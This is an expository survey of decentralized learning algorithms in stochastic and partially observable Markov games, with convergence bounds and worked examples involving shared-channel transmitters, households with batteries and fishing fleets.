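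The definition is a weak condition when $\alpha$ is large. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no change of strategy can gain more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so every game satisfies the definition with that $\alpha$ and a constant $\Psi$. Matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, needs an $\alpha$ this large in the one-shot case, where $\gamma = 0$. Four successive switches by the loser return the players to where they began, and each switch gains 1 for the player who makes it. The changes in $\Psi$ add up to 0 over the cycle, so at least one of them must differ from the player's gain by 1 or more.

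In a 2026 paper, Etesami studies players who see the state, their own actions and their own realised payoffs. Each estimates the advantage $\hat A_i(s,a)$ of an action, meaning how much more it would earn by choosing $a$ now and then returning to its current strategy. It then updates

$$\sigma_i(a\mid s)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\frac{\zeta}{n_i},\;c(s)\,\sigma_i(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat A_i(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

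where $n_i$ is the number of actions, $c(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If two actions have probability 0.5 each and advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, a step with $\eta/(1-\gamma)=0.5$ changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. The floor $\zeta/n_i$ is needed because a player learns about an action only by trying it. When an action with probability 0.01 does come up, the estimate multiplies the result by 99, and without a floor this factor could grow without limit.

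When one player improves its payoff, $\Psi$ rises by the same amount, to within $\alpha$. Several players moving at once can interfere with one another, but the interference is proportional to $\eta^2$, while the gains are proportional to $\eta$. With small enough steps, $\Psi$ therefore rises whenever some player has much to gain. Since $\Psi$ is bounded, players can't have much to gain most of the time.

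Etesami measures this with the gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating alone, averaged over a horizon $T$. He gives two bounds that hold with high probability, up to logarithmic factors:

- **With episodes.** Players keep their strategies until every state has come up a set number of times, and then update them all. The average gap falls at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long.
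- **Without episodes.** Each player updates after every round, from a single payoff, and only in the current state. The rate is $T^{-2/15}$, so halving the bound takes a horizon about 180 times as long.

Both bounds also contain terms that don't shrink with time, which depend on $\alpha$, any systematic error in the estimated advantages, and how strongly one player's action can change the next state. The online bound requires that players who keep trying every action have a minimum chance of reaching any given state within a fixed number of rounds. Chinmay Maheshwari and colleagues had already proved that players with the same information converge in exact potential games without episodes, but they did not prove a rate. With exact gradients instead of samples, earlier methods need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reach an ε-equilibrium.

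An average gap of 0.05 means that the gap is at most 0.1 on at least half of the dates. It doesn't guarantee that the last strategies are good, and the players can't tell from their own data when the gap was small.

### Playing well in an unknown zero-sum game

In zero-sum games, players can also aim for a good payoff without trying to find an equilibrium. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that restarts after each episode of $H$ rounds. Neither player knows the payoff function or the transition kernel in advance, but both see the state, actions and payoffs in each round. A player begins with a prior distribution over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each episode, it draws one game at random from its current distribution, computes an equilibrium of that game by working back from the last round, and plays its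 own strategy from that equilibrium.

The method works because, given the data so far, the game it draws has the same distribution as the true game. On average, the drawn game's equilibrium value therefore equals the true one. In the drawn game, the player's strategy secures that value whatever the opponent does. The player can then fall short only because the same strategies earn less in the true game than in the drawn one, and this difference shrinks as the player sees each combination of state and actions more often. Over $K$ episodes with $S$ states, $A$ and $B$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected total shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

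$$37\,HS\sqrt{ABKH\log(SABKH)} .$$

The bound holds against any learning algorithm the opponent might use, but it is loose. With ten states, ten rounds per episode and two actions each, it exceeds the largest possible shortfall until about 32 million episodes have passed. It is also an average over the prior, so it doesn't protect a player whose prior gives the true game little weight. Yueh and colleagues note that when the opponent's actions are hidden, an earlier algorithm's shortfall grows like $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$.

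The equilibrium value is a modest target. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who chooses at random reaches it on average, although paper would win every round. Competing with the best strategy in hindsight is much harder. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, against some opponents, any learner's regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ rounds is at least of order $\sqrt{2^HT}$ or $T$, whichever is smaller. With 50 rounds per episode, a learner may need about $10^{15}$ episodes before its regret per episode starts to fall.

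Ablin and Cohen show that in symmetric games a player can secure a draw without seeing any payoffs. Their main condition is that in every state, swapping the two players' actions reverses the payoff. The learner sees the states and the opponent's actions but knows neither the payoffs nor the transition kernel, while the opponent may know everything. The idea comes from a "copycat" strategy for one-shot games by Michal Feldman, Adam Kalai and Moshe Tennenholtz. If the learner has played rock against paper exactly as often as paper against rock, and likewise for every other pair, its payoffs cancel in any symmetric game.

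The learner can keep the counts balanced by tracking $D(a,b)$, the number of times it played $a$ against $b$ minus the number of times it played $b$ against $a$. The table $D$ is a symmetric zero-sum game, so some mix of actions has an average of at most 0 in $D$ against every $b$. If the learner plays such a mix for the current $D$ each round, the sum of the squared entries rises by at most 2 per round on average. After $T$ rounds the imbalances are therefore at most of order $\sqrt T$. With $n$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the learner's expected total payoff is then within $n\sqrt{T/2}$ of 0.

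In a stochastic game the learner can keep a separate table for each state. The payoffs in each state nearly cancel however often the state comes up, so the learner doesn't need to know how its actions move the state. Over $T$ episodes, Ablin and Cohen's bound on the distance from a draw is of order $n\sqrt{TSH}$, and they prove that no learner can guarantee a better order. The problem is no harder when only the whole game's payoff is symmetric, because they show how to convert such a game into one that is symmetric in every state. However, the learner doesn't find an equilibrium strategy, and it gives up any chance to profit from a weak opponent.

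### What each method needs and reaches

Posterior sampling and the copycat strategy protect a player against any opponent. The other guarantees assume that all players follow the prescribed method.

| Method | What a player sees besides the state and its own actions | Games covered | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play with slow values | rival's actions; it knows its payoff function and the transition kernel | zero-sum | beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium |
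| The same with unknown payoffs | rival's actions, own payoffs | zero-sum | values close to equilibrium, with an error proportional to the rate of experiments |
| Mixed rules of Zhu and colleagues | own payoffs; it need not see the state | zero-sum, with states drawn independently | current strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium that ignores the state |
| Q-learning in phases | own payoffs | weakly acyclic | current strategies are an equilibrium with high probability |
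| Satisficing search | own payoffs | symmetric | current strategies are an ε-equilibrium with high probability |
| Independent gradient steps | own payoffs | α-potential | small average gap, plus a fixed error |
| Posterior sampling | rival's actions, payoffs | zero-sum, in episodes | average payoff at least close to the equilibrium value |
| Copycat strategy | rival's actions | symmetric zero-sum, in episodes | average payoff close to 0 |

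## How can players learn when each sees only its own state and payoff?

The shops of the previous section could at least see the state. A transmitter with a private buffer sees only its own buffer, its own actions and what it earns. If the chains are independent, it can still learn, because its average payoff in the virtual game is linear in its own occupancy measure $\rho_i$. It needs one number for each pair of state and action, the average payoff there given how the others spend their time:

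$$v_i(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{s_{-i},a_{-i}}\Big[\prod_{j\ne i}\rho_j(s_j,a_j)\Big]\,r_i(s,a).$$

For a transmitter with a full buffer, sending is worth $1-4y_j$, where $y_j$ is the share of rounds in which the rival sends, and waiting is worth 0. Players have to estimate these values from a limited number of ordinary rounds, while their rivals are also learning. They can't find the values by repeating the virtual game, because each choice in that game represents playing a strategy forever.

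### Learning in batches

In the algorithm of Etesami, all players keep their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds and then update together. Each player knows its own transition kernel, so it can compute its polytope of feasible measures. It also keeps a running score $Y_i(s_i,a_i)$ for every pair. A batch goes as follows:

1. The player turns its current measure $\rho_i$ into a strategy and plays it for $d$ rounds without recording anything.
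2. The next time it visits each state, it divides the payoff by the probability with which its strategy chose the action it took. The result is the estimate $R_i(s_i,a_i)$ for that action. The other actions in that state get 0.
3. The batch ends once every player has visited all its states.
4. The player adds $\eta R_i$ to its scores, where $\eta$ is the step size, and moves to the feasible measure that maximises $\langle\rho_i,Y_i\rangle-h(\rho_i)$.

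The first term in step 4 is the sum of each share multiplied by its score. The function $h$, called a regulariser, keeps the player from jumping straight to the corner with the highest score. If $h$ is half the sum of the squared shares, the new measure is the feasible point closest to the score vector. The method is called dual averaging because the player accumulates payoff estimates rather than strategies. In mirror descent, a close relative, the player steps from its current measure instead of starting again from the total score.

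Suppose a transmitter with a full buffer sends with probability 0.25, and its rival sends in 10% of rounds. Sending is then worth $1-0.4=0.6$ on average. When the transmitter sends, it records $1/0.25=4$ after a success and $-3/0.25=-12$ after a collision. When it waits, it records 0 for sending. The average record is $0.25\,(0.9\cdot4-0.1\cdot12)=0.6$, which equals the average value of sending.

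This requires the rival to be in its long-run pattern when the transmitter takes its sample. The sampling time depends only on the transmitter's own buffer, so it gives no information about the rival. The batch's start time does give some, because the previous batch lasted until the slowest player had finished, but that information fades during the unrecorded rounds. If each round multiplies the gap between two distributions over a player's states by at most $e^{-1/\tau}$, Etesami bounds the average error of each estimate after $d$ unrecorded rounds by $e^{-d/\tau}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1. For the transmitters, the factor is 1/2 and payoffs range over 4 units, so the error after ten unrecorded rounds is at most 0.004. With several rivals, the error can grow in proportion to their number, but a slightly longer wait offsets this.

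As in the potential games of the previous section, the players need a floor, which Etesami sets by requiring each player to spend at least a share $\delta_i$ of rounds on every pair of state and action. This lowers payoffs only slightly. For example, a transmitter whose rival always sends when it can does best by staying silent, and with a floor of $\delta$ it loses $\delta/3$ per round.

### What a small gap means

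Etesami measures progress with a function that Hukukane Nikaidô and Kazuo Isoda introduced in 1955:

$$\Psi(\theta,\rho)=\sum_i\big[V_i(\theta_i,\rho_{-i})-V_i(\rho)\big].$$

It adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from $\rho_i$ to $\theta_i$. The gap is its largest value over all $\theta$. If the gap at $\rho$ is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε, so $\rho$ is an ε-equilibrium. For example, the gap is 1/9 when both transmitters send in a sixth of rounds.

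The learning theorem bounds something weaker, the averaged gap:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\frac{\sum_k\eta_k\,\Psi(\theta,\rho^k)}{\sum_k\eta_k},$$

where $\rho^k$ is the profile in batch $k$. The maximum is outside the average, so each player must use the same alternative $\theta_i$ in every batch. The averaged gap is therefore the sum of the players' regrets. In the previous section, the average was over the largest gain available on each date, which is a stricter test. For the earlier rock-paper-scissors players, who cycle through their moves in step and have no regret, the averaged gap is 0, but the gap is always 2, because each could gain 1 by switching.

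So a vanishing averaged gap doesn't mean that the players ever come near an equilibrium. But Etesami proves that if the measures converge to some point with positive probability, that point is an ε-equilibrium.

With step sizes that shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt k$, the number of batches needed for an averaged gap below ε grows roughly with the square of

$$\frac{n}{p\,\varepsilon}\sum_i\frac{|S_i||A_i|}{\delta_i},$$

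where $p$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Each batch lasts about $\tau\max_i|S_i|$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The bound involves only the players' own states, so adding players does not make it explode as the number of joint states does. But it is expensive in other ways. Cutting the failure probability from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many batches. The floor $\delta_i$ must also shrink in proportion to the error allowed, as the $\delta/3$ above suggests, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many batches, and not four.

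### When the average strategy is an equilibrium

If play doesn't settle, the players might still use the average of their past measures. This can fail for the transmitters, because the average of the equilibria (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3) is (1/6, 1/6), which is not an equilibrium.

Etesami shows that averaging works in socially concave games, a class that Eyal Even-Dar, Yishay Mansour and Uri Nadav used in 2009 for one-shot games. The virtual game is socially concave if

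- for some positive weights $\lambda_i$, the sum $\sum_i\lambda_iV_i(\rho)$ is a concave function of the whole profile $\rho$, and
- each $V_i$ is convex in the other players' measures when $\rho_i$ is fixed.

The first condition implies that the players' weighted total payoff at the average profile is at least the average of their past totals. The second implies that any fixed alternative $\theta_i$ earns no more against the others' average measures than it earned on average against their actual ones. Together, they imply that, with each player's gain weighted by $\lambda_i$, the gap at the average profile is at most the average of the past gaps, which the algorithm reduces. Under social concavity, the same number of batches as in the bound above therefore yields an ε-equilibrium.

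Every zero-sum game between two players with independent chains qualifies, because the payoffs add to 0 and each is linear in the opponent's measure. The transmitter game doesn't qualify, because any weighted sum of its payoffs contains a negative multiple of $y_1y_2$, which is neither concave nor convex.

Etesami's second example is games with any number of players whose payoffs add up to a constant. This can't be right in general. Any two-player game becomes constant-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and collects whatever the others leave. A fast method for constant-sum games would then also find close approximations to equilibria in all two-player games, which is PPAD-hard. The argument averages the logarithms of the probabilities in mixed strategies, but the result may not be a strategy. For example, averaging the logarithms of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and converting back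 gives (0.3, 0.3), which doesn't add up to 1.

Etesami also analyses a version based on mirror descent. The player multiplies each share by an exponential of its payoff estimate, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and moves to the nearest feasible measure in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this version the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and does not depend on the floor. However, the guarantee is for the expected average measure, which is the mean over many runs of the whole learning process, so a single run may end elsewhere.

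### Households with batteries

Etesami tested dual averaging on a simulated energy market with two or five households. On each day, household $i$ has $s_i$ units of stored energy and consumes $a_i$, both whole numbers from 0 to 7. It buys the shortfall $(a_i-s_i)^+$, keeps whatever it didn't use, and adds a random harvest from its solar panel, up to the battery's capacity of 7. The price per unit is $\lambda$ times the total number of units that all households buy, and a household's payoff is

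$$\tfrac1{49}\big[a_i^2-\text{price}\times(a_i-s_i)^+\big].$$

With $\lambda=1.5$, the households interfere with one another much as the transmitters do. Suppose two households each have 3 units stored and intend to use them. If the neighbour buys nothing, a household's best choice is to buy 4 more units, which earns 25/49 for the day, while buying none earns 9/49. If the neighbour buys 4, buying 4 earns only 1/49, and the household's best choice is to buy none.

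With free energy ($\lambda=0$), average payoffs approached 1, the most a household can get. This is an easy test, because no household's payoff then depends on the others and the best choice is to consume 7 units every day. With $\lambda=1.5$, average payoffs levelled off after about 2,000 batches with both two and five households. Each batch began with 500 unrecorded rounds, so this took at least a million simulated days, or about 2,700 years.

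The payoff plots show that play settled down, which by Etesami's theorem suggests an approximate equilibrium, but they don't directly measure the gap, meaning how much a household could still gain. The published settings also don't fit the results. The step size was $0.02/k$ in batch $k$, so the steps add up to only 0.16 over 2,000 batches, and the regulariser $1000x^2$ divides the scores by 2,000 before they affect the shares. With these settings the strategies would hardly have moved, so one of the values is probably a misprint.

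### Players who don't know their own transition kernel

Qin and Etesami drop the assumption that players know their own transition kernels. A household, for example, may not know how much sun to expect. Each player now chooses shares $q_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ for triples of state, action and next state, which determine both a strategy and a transition kernel. The kernel must be consistent with what the player has seen so far.

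To check this, the player counts how often it has taken each action in each state and where that led. After $k$ batches and $N$ visits to a pair, it accepts any kernel whose probabilities for that pair are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2nk^2|A_i||S_i|^2/p\big)}{2N}}$$

of the observed frequencies. With probability at least $1-p$, the true kernels of all players stay within these limits forever. The limits are linear in the shares, so the player still maximises over a polytope.

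Suppose a transmitter doesn't know the probability $f$ that its empty buffer fills in a round. After 100 batches, it has observed 100 rounds with an empty buffer, and the buffer filled in 45 of them. With $p=0.05$, the margin of error is 0.28, so $f$ could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. The transmitter can send in at most a fraction $f/(1+f)$ of rounds, so it knows only that this limit is between 0.15 and 0.42. After 10,000 batches and 10,000 such observations, the margin is 0.035.

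Until then, its plans can be slightly wrong. If the transmitter believes that $f=0.6$ and wants to send in 30% of rounds, it sends from a full buffer with probability 0.6. Because the true value is $f=0.5$, it sends in only 27% of rounds.

Qin and Etesami also change how players estimate payoffs. A batch now lasts until every player has taken every action in every state, and each player records one payoff for each state-action pair, without dividing it by anything. This makes the estimates less erratic but can make batches much longer. Qin and Etesami's bound on batch length is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, which is about 1.6 million for the floor in the household simulation. Players need either a signal that the slowest of them has finished or a fixed batch length long enough to be safe. The fixed length adds a small error. Etesami's first algorithm also needs a signal or a fixed length.

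In a longer version of their paper, *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (2023), Qin and Etesami bound the averaged gap for arbitrary payoffs. They split the gap into the error from wrong kernels, the regret mirror descent would have with perfect estimates, and the error from noisy payoff estimates. After $K$ batches, each part is of order $1/\sqrt K$. One term of the bound is $\sum_i|A_i||S_i|^2/\sqrt K$. For two households with eight actions and eight states each, this term falls to 0.1 after about $10^8$ batches.

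### Updating in every round

Etesami later removed the batches and the signals. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, each player takes a mirror-descent step after every round, using only the payoff it just received. It divides that payoff by the share of rounds it currently plans to spend on the pair it just visited, so a payoff of 1 and a share of 0.2 give an estimate of 5. With a step size of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ = 1 million rounds, this raises the planned share of every triple that begins with this pair by 0.005, and the player then moves to the nearest feasible point.

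A player updates its limits on the transition kernel only when the count for some pair reaches a power of two. A million visits to a pair therefore trigger only 20 updates, and between updates the margin is at most $\sqrt2$ times as wide as it needs to be. Each player updates on its own schedule.

The proof is harder than before because nobody's strategy stays fixed long enough to reach its long-run pattern. Etesami compares each round with an imaginary one in which everyone had kept their strategies from $D$ rounds earlier. This gives the imaginary players time to settle into their long-run patterns, and the real players' strategies hardly change over those $D$ rounds because their steps are small. For two transmitters over a million rounds, with a failure probability of 5%, $D$ is about 96.

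With high probability, every player's regret per round against any fixed stationary strategy that respects the floor is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{C_2}{T}.$$

The constants depend on the floor, on how fast the effect of past states on the players' chains fades, and on the numbers of states and actions each player has. They also grow roughly in proportion to the number of players. Ten households with eight states each have about a billion joint states, but the only state count in the bound is each household's eight.

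However, the theorem applies only if $T$ is at least $256\,S^3A\,H^4/\delta^4$, where $S$ and $A$ are the largest numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the longest expected time any player may need to visit all its states. With eight states and eight actions, $H$ is at least 7 and $\delta$ is less than 1/64, so $T$ must exceed $4\times10^{16}$ rounds. The theorem shows how the difficulty of learning grows with the size of the game, but a household can't use it to predict when to expect good results.

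For arbitrary payoffs, low regret yields only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw links the players' strategies. Suppose the transmitters alternate between (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), holding each profile for long stretches of equal length. Each earns 1/6 on average, while the best fixed strategy would have earned 1/9, so neither has any regret. But no single strategy profile describes their play. Stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even with independent chains, so no fast algorithm is likely to find them for all payoffs.

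### Variational stability

The players' strategies themselves converge if the game has a variationally stable equilibrium. This is a profile $\rho^*$ such that

$$\Psi(\rho^*,\rho)=\sum_i\big[V_i(\rho^*_i,\rho_{-i})-V_i(\rho)\big]>0\qquad\text{for every feasible }\rho\ne\rho^*.$$

At any other profile, the players' gains from each switching alone to its part of $\rho^*$ have a positive sum. A gradient step, in which each player moves its shares in proportion to the numbers $v_i$, then brings the profile closer to $\rho^*$ overall. A step of size $\eta$ changes half the squared distance to $\rho^*$ by at most $-\eta\,\Psi(\rho^*,\rho)$ plus a term of order $\eta^2$. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one, the first term outweighs the second.

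Under this condition, Qin and Etesami prove that the strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, where ε is the small loss due to the floor. The online algorithm has the same guarantee when its step sizes are proportional to $t^{-a}$, with $1/2 < a \le 1$. Neither result gives a rate of convergence. For the original batch algorithm, Etesami had shown only that, under a stronger form of the condition, play comes close to the equilibrium infinitely often.

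Qin and Etesami present variational stability as a relaxation of monotonicity, a standard condition in one-shot games, but it is still very restrictive in the virtual game. When everyone except player $i$ plays $\rho^*$, the definition requires $\rho^*_i$ to earn strictly more than any other measure of player $i$. Since the payoff is linear in $\rho_i$, a unique best reply must be a corner of the polytope, so in a stable equilibrium each player uses a single action in each state, apart from the experiments that the floor requires. Variational stability therefore excludes matching pennies and every other game whose only equilibrium requires randomising. But matching pennies is socially concave, so the average strategies still approach its equilibrium.

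A game with two equilibria can't have a stable one either, because in the second equilibrium no player gains by switching to anything. The transmitter game has three. Suppose both transmitters take gradient steps, so that each adds half of $1-4y_j$ to its own share and stays between 0 and 1/3. They start near the symmetric equilibrium (1/4, 1/4):

| Step | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Value of sending for player 1 | Value of sending for player 2 |
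|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 1 |

Player 2 sends slightly more than a quarter of the time, so player 1 sends less. Sending then becomes more attractive to player 2, and after three steps only player 2 sends.

The symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point. Away from the limits, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference $y_1-y_2$ by $1+4\eta$ and the distance of the average share from 1/4 by $1-4\eta$ (1.4 and 0.6 when $\eta=0.1$). Two transmitters that start with equal shares approach (1/4, 1/4), but any difference between them grows. With small steps, the transmitter that starts with the larger share gets the channel. In Qin and Etesami's algorithm, all players start from a uniform measure, so chance differences in the first few payoffs determine which of two identical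 transmitters gets the channel.

The definition of stability fails at the table's starting point. Player 1's payoff would fall by 0.002 if it alone moved from 0.20 to 1/4, and player 2's would fall by the same amount if it alone moved from 0.26 to 1/4. If the payoff from a collision were 0 instead of −3, the payoff from sending would be $1-y_j$, which is at least 2/3. Both transmitters would then send whenever they could, which would be a stable equilibrium.

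### Learning with more information or a potential

In zero-sum games, players can learn even if the influence of past states fades slowly, provided each knows the opponent's past strategies. In *Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021) study an episodic game between two players with independent chains. Each player uses the opponent's latest strategy to estimate how likely the opponent is to be in each state, and averages its own estimated payoffs over those states. It then shifts probability towards the better actions, with a penalty for large changes. Total regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so regret per round falls at the same rate as in the online algorithm. The transmitters couldn't use this method, because they don't know each other's past strategies.

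The transmitter game has a potential function, $\Phi=y_1+y_2-4y_1y_2$, because each player's gain from changing its own share equals the change in $\Phi$. In the table above, $\Phi$ rises from 0.252 to 0.273, 0.329 and finally 1/3. A game with a potential can have several equilibria, and the players may reach any that they can get to by increasing the potential at each step. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* cites a 2025 result by Khaled Nakhleh and colleagues for games that combine independent chains with a potential. Players in these games use fictitious play and incur a penalty, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the control they exert over their chains. Play converges to a Nash equilibrium in the long run.

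Ordinary fictitious play leads the transmitters to the same outcome as gradient steps. If player 1 believes its rival sends 26% of the time, it stops sending, and if player 2 believes its rival sends 20% of the time, it sends whenever it can. Each then sees its belief confirmed. But a transmitter that can't hear the channel has no record of its rival's sends to base such a belief on, so it has to rely on its own payoffs.

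## How can players learn when the whole history matters?

In the previous section, each transmitter knew whether its own buffer was full. Now suppose that each reads its buffer through a faulty gauge that is right 55% of the time. One reading reveals little, so a transmitter should combine it with earlier readings and its own past actions. With two possible readings and two possible actions each round, a transmitter can have over a million different records after ten rounds. This is an example of a partially observable Markov game, in which each player gets only partial or noisy observations of the state. A rule that uses the full record needs more memory every round, so researchers look for a short summary that loses little.

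### How fast old evidence fades

The simplest way to summarize the history is to keep only a window of the last $m$ observations and actions, which the player treats as the state. This works if older evidence would barely change the player's belief. A filter, the procedure that turns observations into a belief, is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence end up with nearly the same belief.

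Suppose the two fishing fleets share a stock that is either high or low and stays the same from one season to the next with probability 0.7. The survey is right 60% of the time. Fleet A initially believes that the stock is high with probability 0.9, and fleet B with probability 0.1. When the season changes, a belief $b$ that the stock is high becomes $0.3+0.4b$, so the fleets' beliefs move to 0.66 and 0.34. If the survey then reports a high stock, Bayes' rule updates them to 0.744 and 0.436.

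| Surveys so far, all reporting "high" | Fleet A's belief | Fleet B's belief | Gap | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.436 | 0.309 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.629 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.016 | 0.104 |

The last column holds whatever the surveys report. A change of season multiplies any gap by 0.4. Bayes' rule can widen it again, but at most by the factor 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so each season multiplies the gap by at most $0.4\times1.5=0.6$. Sang and Maheshwari use the general version of this calculation:

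$$\alpha=\tau\,\max_y\frac{\max_s E(y\mid s)}{\min_s E(y\mid s)},$$

where $E(y\mid s)$ is the probability of observation $y$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that the current state can make to the distribution of the next one. If $\alpha<1$, the influence of an old belief shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^\ell$ over $\ell$ rounds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the survey were right 80% of the time, $\alpha$ would be $0.4\times4=1.6$ and the guarantee would be vacuous, although the fleets' beliefs would still converge by a factor of at least 0.44 a season. A stock that never changes is a real obstacle, because $\tau$ is then 1 and an old survey is as informative as a new one. Windows therefore work well for hidden facts that go out of date, but poorly for a firm's permanent private cost.

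### A finite game in place of an infinite one

In April 2026, Sang and Maheshwari proved that windows can give an approximate equilibrium of a discounted game that never ends. The state of their truncated game is the last $\ell$ pieces of common information. In each state, a player chooses a prescription that maps the last $\ell$ pieces of its private information to an action. Computing expected payoffs also requires assuming a belief at the start of the window, and any fixed belief will do. The truncated game has finitely many states and actions, so it has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. The players then use that equilibrium in the original game.

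The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The rules that determine what players learn, and what becomes public, don't change over time.
2. The public belief doesn't depend on the players' strategies, as in the work of Nayyar and colleagues.
3. Forgetting common information older than $\ell$ rounds changes the public belief by at most $f(\ell)$.
4. Forgetting equally old private information changes the probabilities of what becomes public next by at most $g(\ell)$.
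5. Forgetting both changes a player's own belief, about the state and the others' recent information, by at most $h(\ell)$.

The three errors must go to 0 as $\ell$ grows. If no payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, no player can then gain more than

$$\varepsilon(\ell)=\frac{2M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[4f(\ell)+4\gamma g(\ell)+h(\ell)\big]$$

by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears twice because a wrong belief in one round distorts the player's estimate of everything that follows, and the player makes such an error in every round.

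In Sang and Maheshwari's example, everyone sees a noisy public signal of a hidden state, and the only player who can influence that state has no private information. This could describe a regulator who sets fishing quotas for fleets whose private fuel costs change every season and are unrelated to earlier ones. Then $f(\ell)=h(\ell)=\alpha^\ell$ and $g(\ell)=0$, so the error is at most $10M\alpha^\ell/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\alpha=0.6$, $\gamma=0.9$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes a window of 19 seasons. If there are two possible quotas and two survey results, the truncated game has $4^{19}$, or about 270 billion, states, which is finite but far too many to go through one by one. The bound covers the worst case, and the table above suggests that much shorter windows may be enough.

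The second assumption is more restrictive than the arithmetic because it rules out signalling. Sang and Maheshwari also assume that someone who knows the game computes the equilibrium, and they give no method for learning it.

### Learning from a noisy record of one's own state

Philip Jordan and Maryam Kamgarpour give a learning algorithm in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026). As with the transmitters, each player's state follows its own independent Markov chain, but here players see only a noisy reading of their own state. The game restarts after every $H$ rounds, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each round's payoffs have a potential function that accounts for changes in a player's state as well as its action.

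They assume that each new action and reading multiplies the gap between two beliefs by at most $1-\rho$. If players treat windows of $m$ readings as states, they get a new game whose values differ from the true ones by at most

$$e_m=4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

An ε-equilibrium of the window game is therefore an $(\varepsilon+2e_m)$-equilibrium of the original. The window game is also a Markov α-potential game with $\alpha=2e_m$. The potential carries over because the chains are independent, and the windows introduce only a small error.

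Each player runs the same procedure on its own data:

1. It plays many episodes with its current strategy, choosing at random with a small probability.
2. From its own record, it estimates how one window leads to the next and what each action earns on average after each window.
3. It works back from the last round to estimate the value of every action in every window.
4. In each window, it moves a fraction of the probability to the best action. The fraction shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ over the updates $k=1,2,\dots$

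Moving only a fraction keeps the players from swapping places forever, as the two friends could.

Under two further assumptions, Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, at least one of the strategy profiles along the way is an ε-equilibrium. First, every reading must have probability at least $\beta$ in every state, which players can arrange by adding noise to their own gauges. Second, current play must reach the windows that a best reply would reach, and not much less often. The second assumption is hard to check in advance because it concerns the path the algorithm takes.

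The method needs a quasi-polynomial amount of data, which grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ but more slowly than an exponential. The window has to grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\rho$, and each extra round of memory multiplies the data required. With two actions, $\beta=0.45$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor in the theorem is almost 2,000 per extra round. The amount of data doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players, because each player estimates only its own windows.

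The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the word "equilibrium" may suggest. Players don't learn which of their profiles was the good one. Their strategies aren't stationary, because they depend on the round within the episode as well as on the window. The theorem allows a deviator to remember all its readings and actions but not its payoffs, even though players learn from payoffs. A player who remembered its payoffs could know more, as in the guessing game with independent chains.

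### Two simulated games

In the first test, two transmitters share a channel for six rounds. Each gets 0.5 per round, plus 0.3 for sending when it has a packet, minus 0.15 for any attempt, and minus 0.35 if both send. A transmitter that believes it has a packet with probability $p$ expects to gain $0.3p-0.15$ by sending on a free channel, so sending helps only if $p$ is above one half. Starting from $p=0.5$, one "full" reading on the 55% gauge raises $p$ to 0.55. If the transmitter waits and gets a second "full" reading, $p$ rises to 0.62 and the expected gain from sending rises from 0.015 to 0.036.

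This game is small enough to compute exactly how much a player could gain by switching to any strategy based on its full record. That gain fell by a factor of ten to a hundred within about 20 updates, then levelled off, at a lower level for longer windows. Windows of five and six rounds gave the same result because a player has seen at most five rounds before the last one.

The theory predicts this pattern but not its size. Jordan and Kamgarpour calculate that $\rho$ is only about 0.004 here, because an unsent packet usually stays in the buffer for many rounds. The error bound $e_m$ is therefore above 140 for every window shorter than the episode, while no player can earn more than 6, so the guarantee is uninformative in this game even though the method worked. A deviator would also get extra information from its payoffs, since the payoff after a send reveals whether the buffer held a packet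 and whether the rival sent. That probably matters little here, because a transmitter that has just sent is unlikely to have another packet next round.

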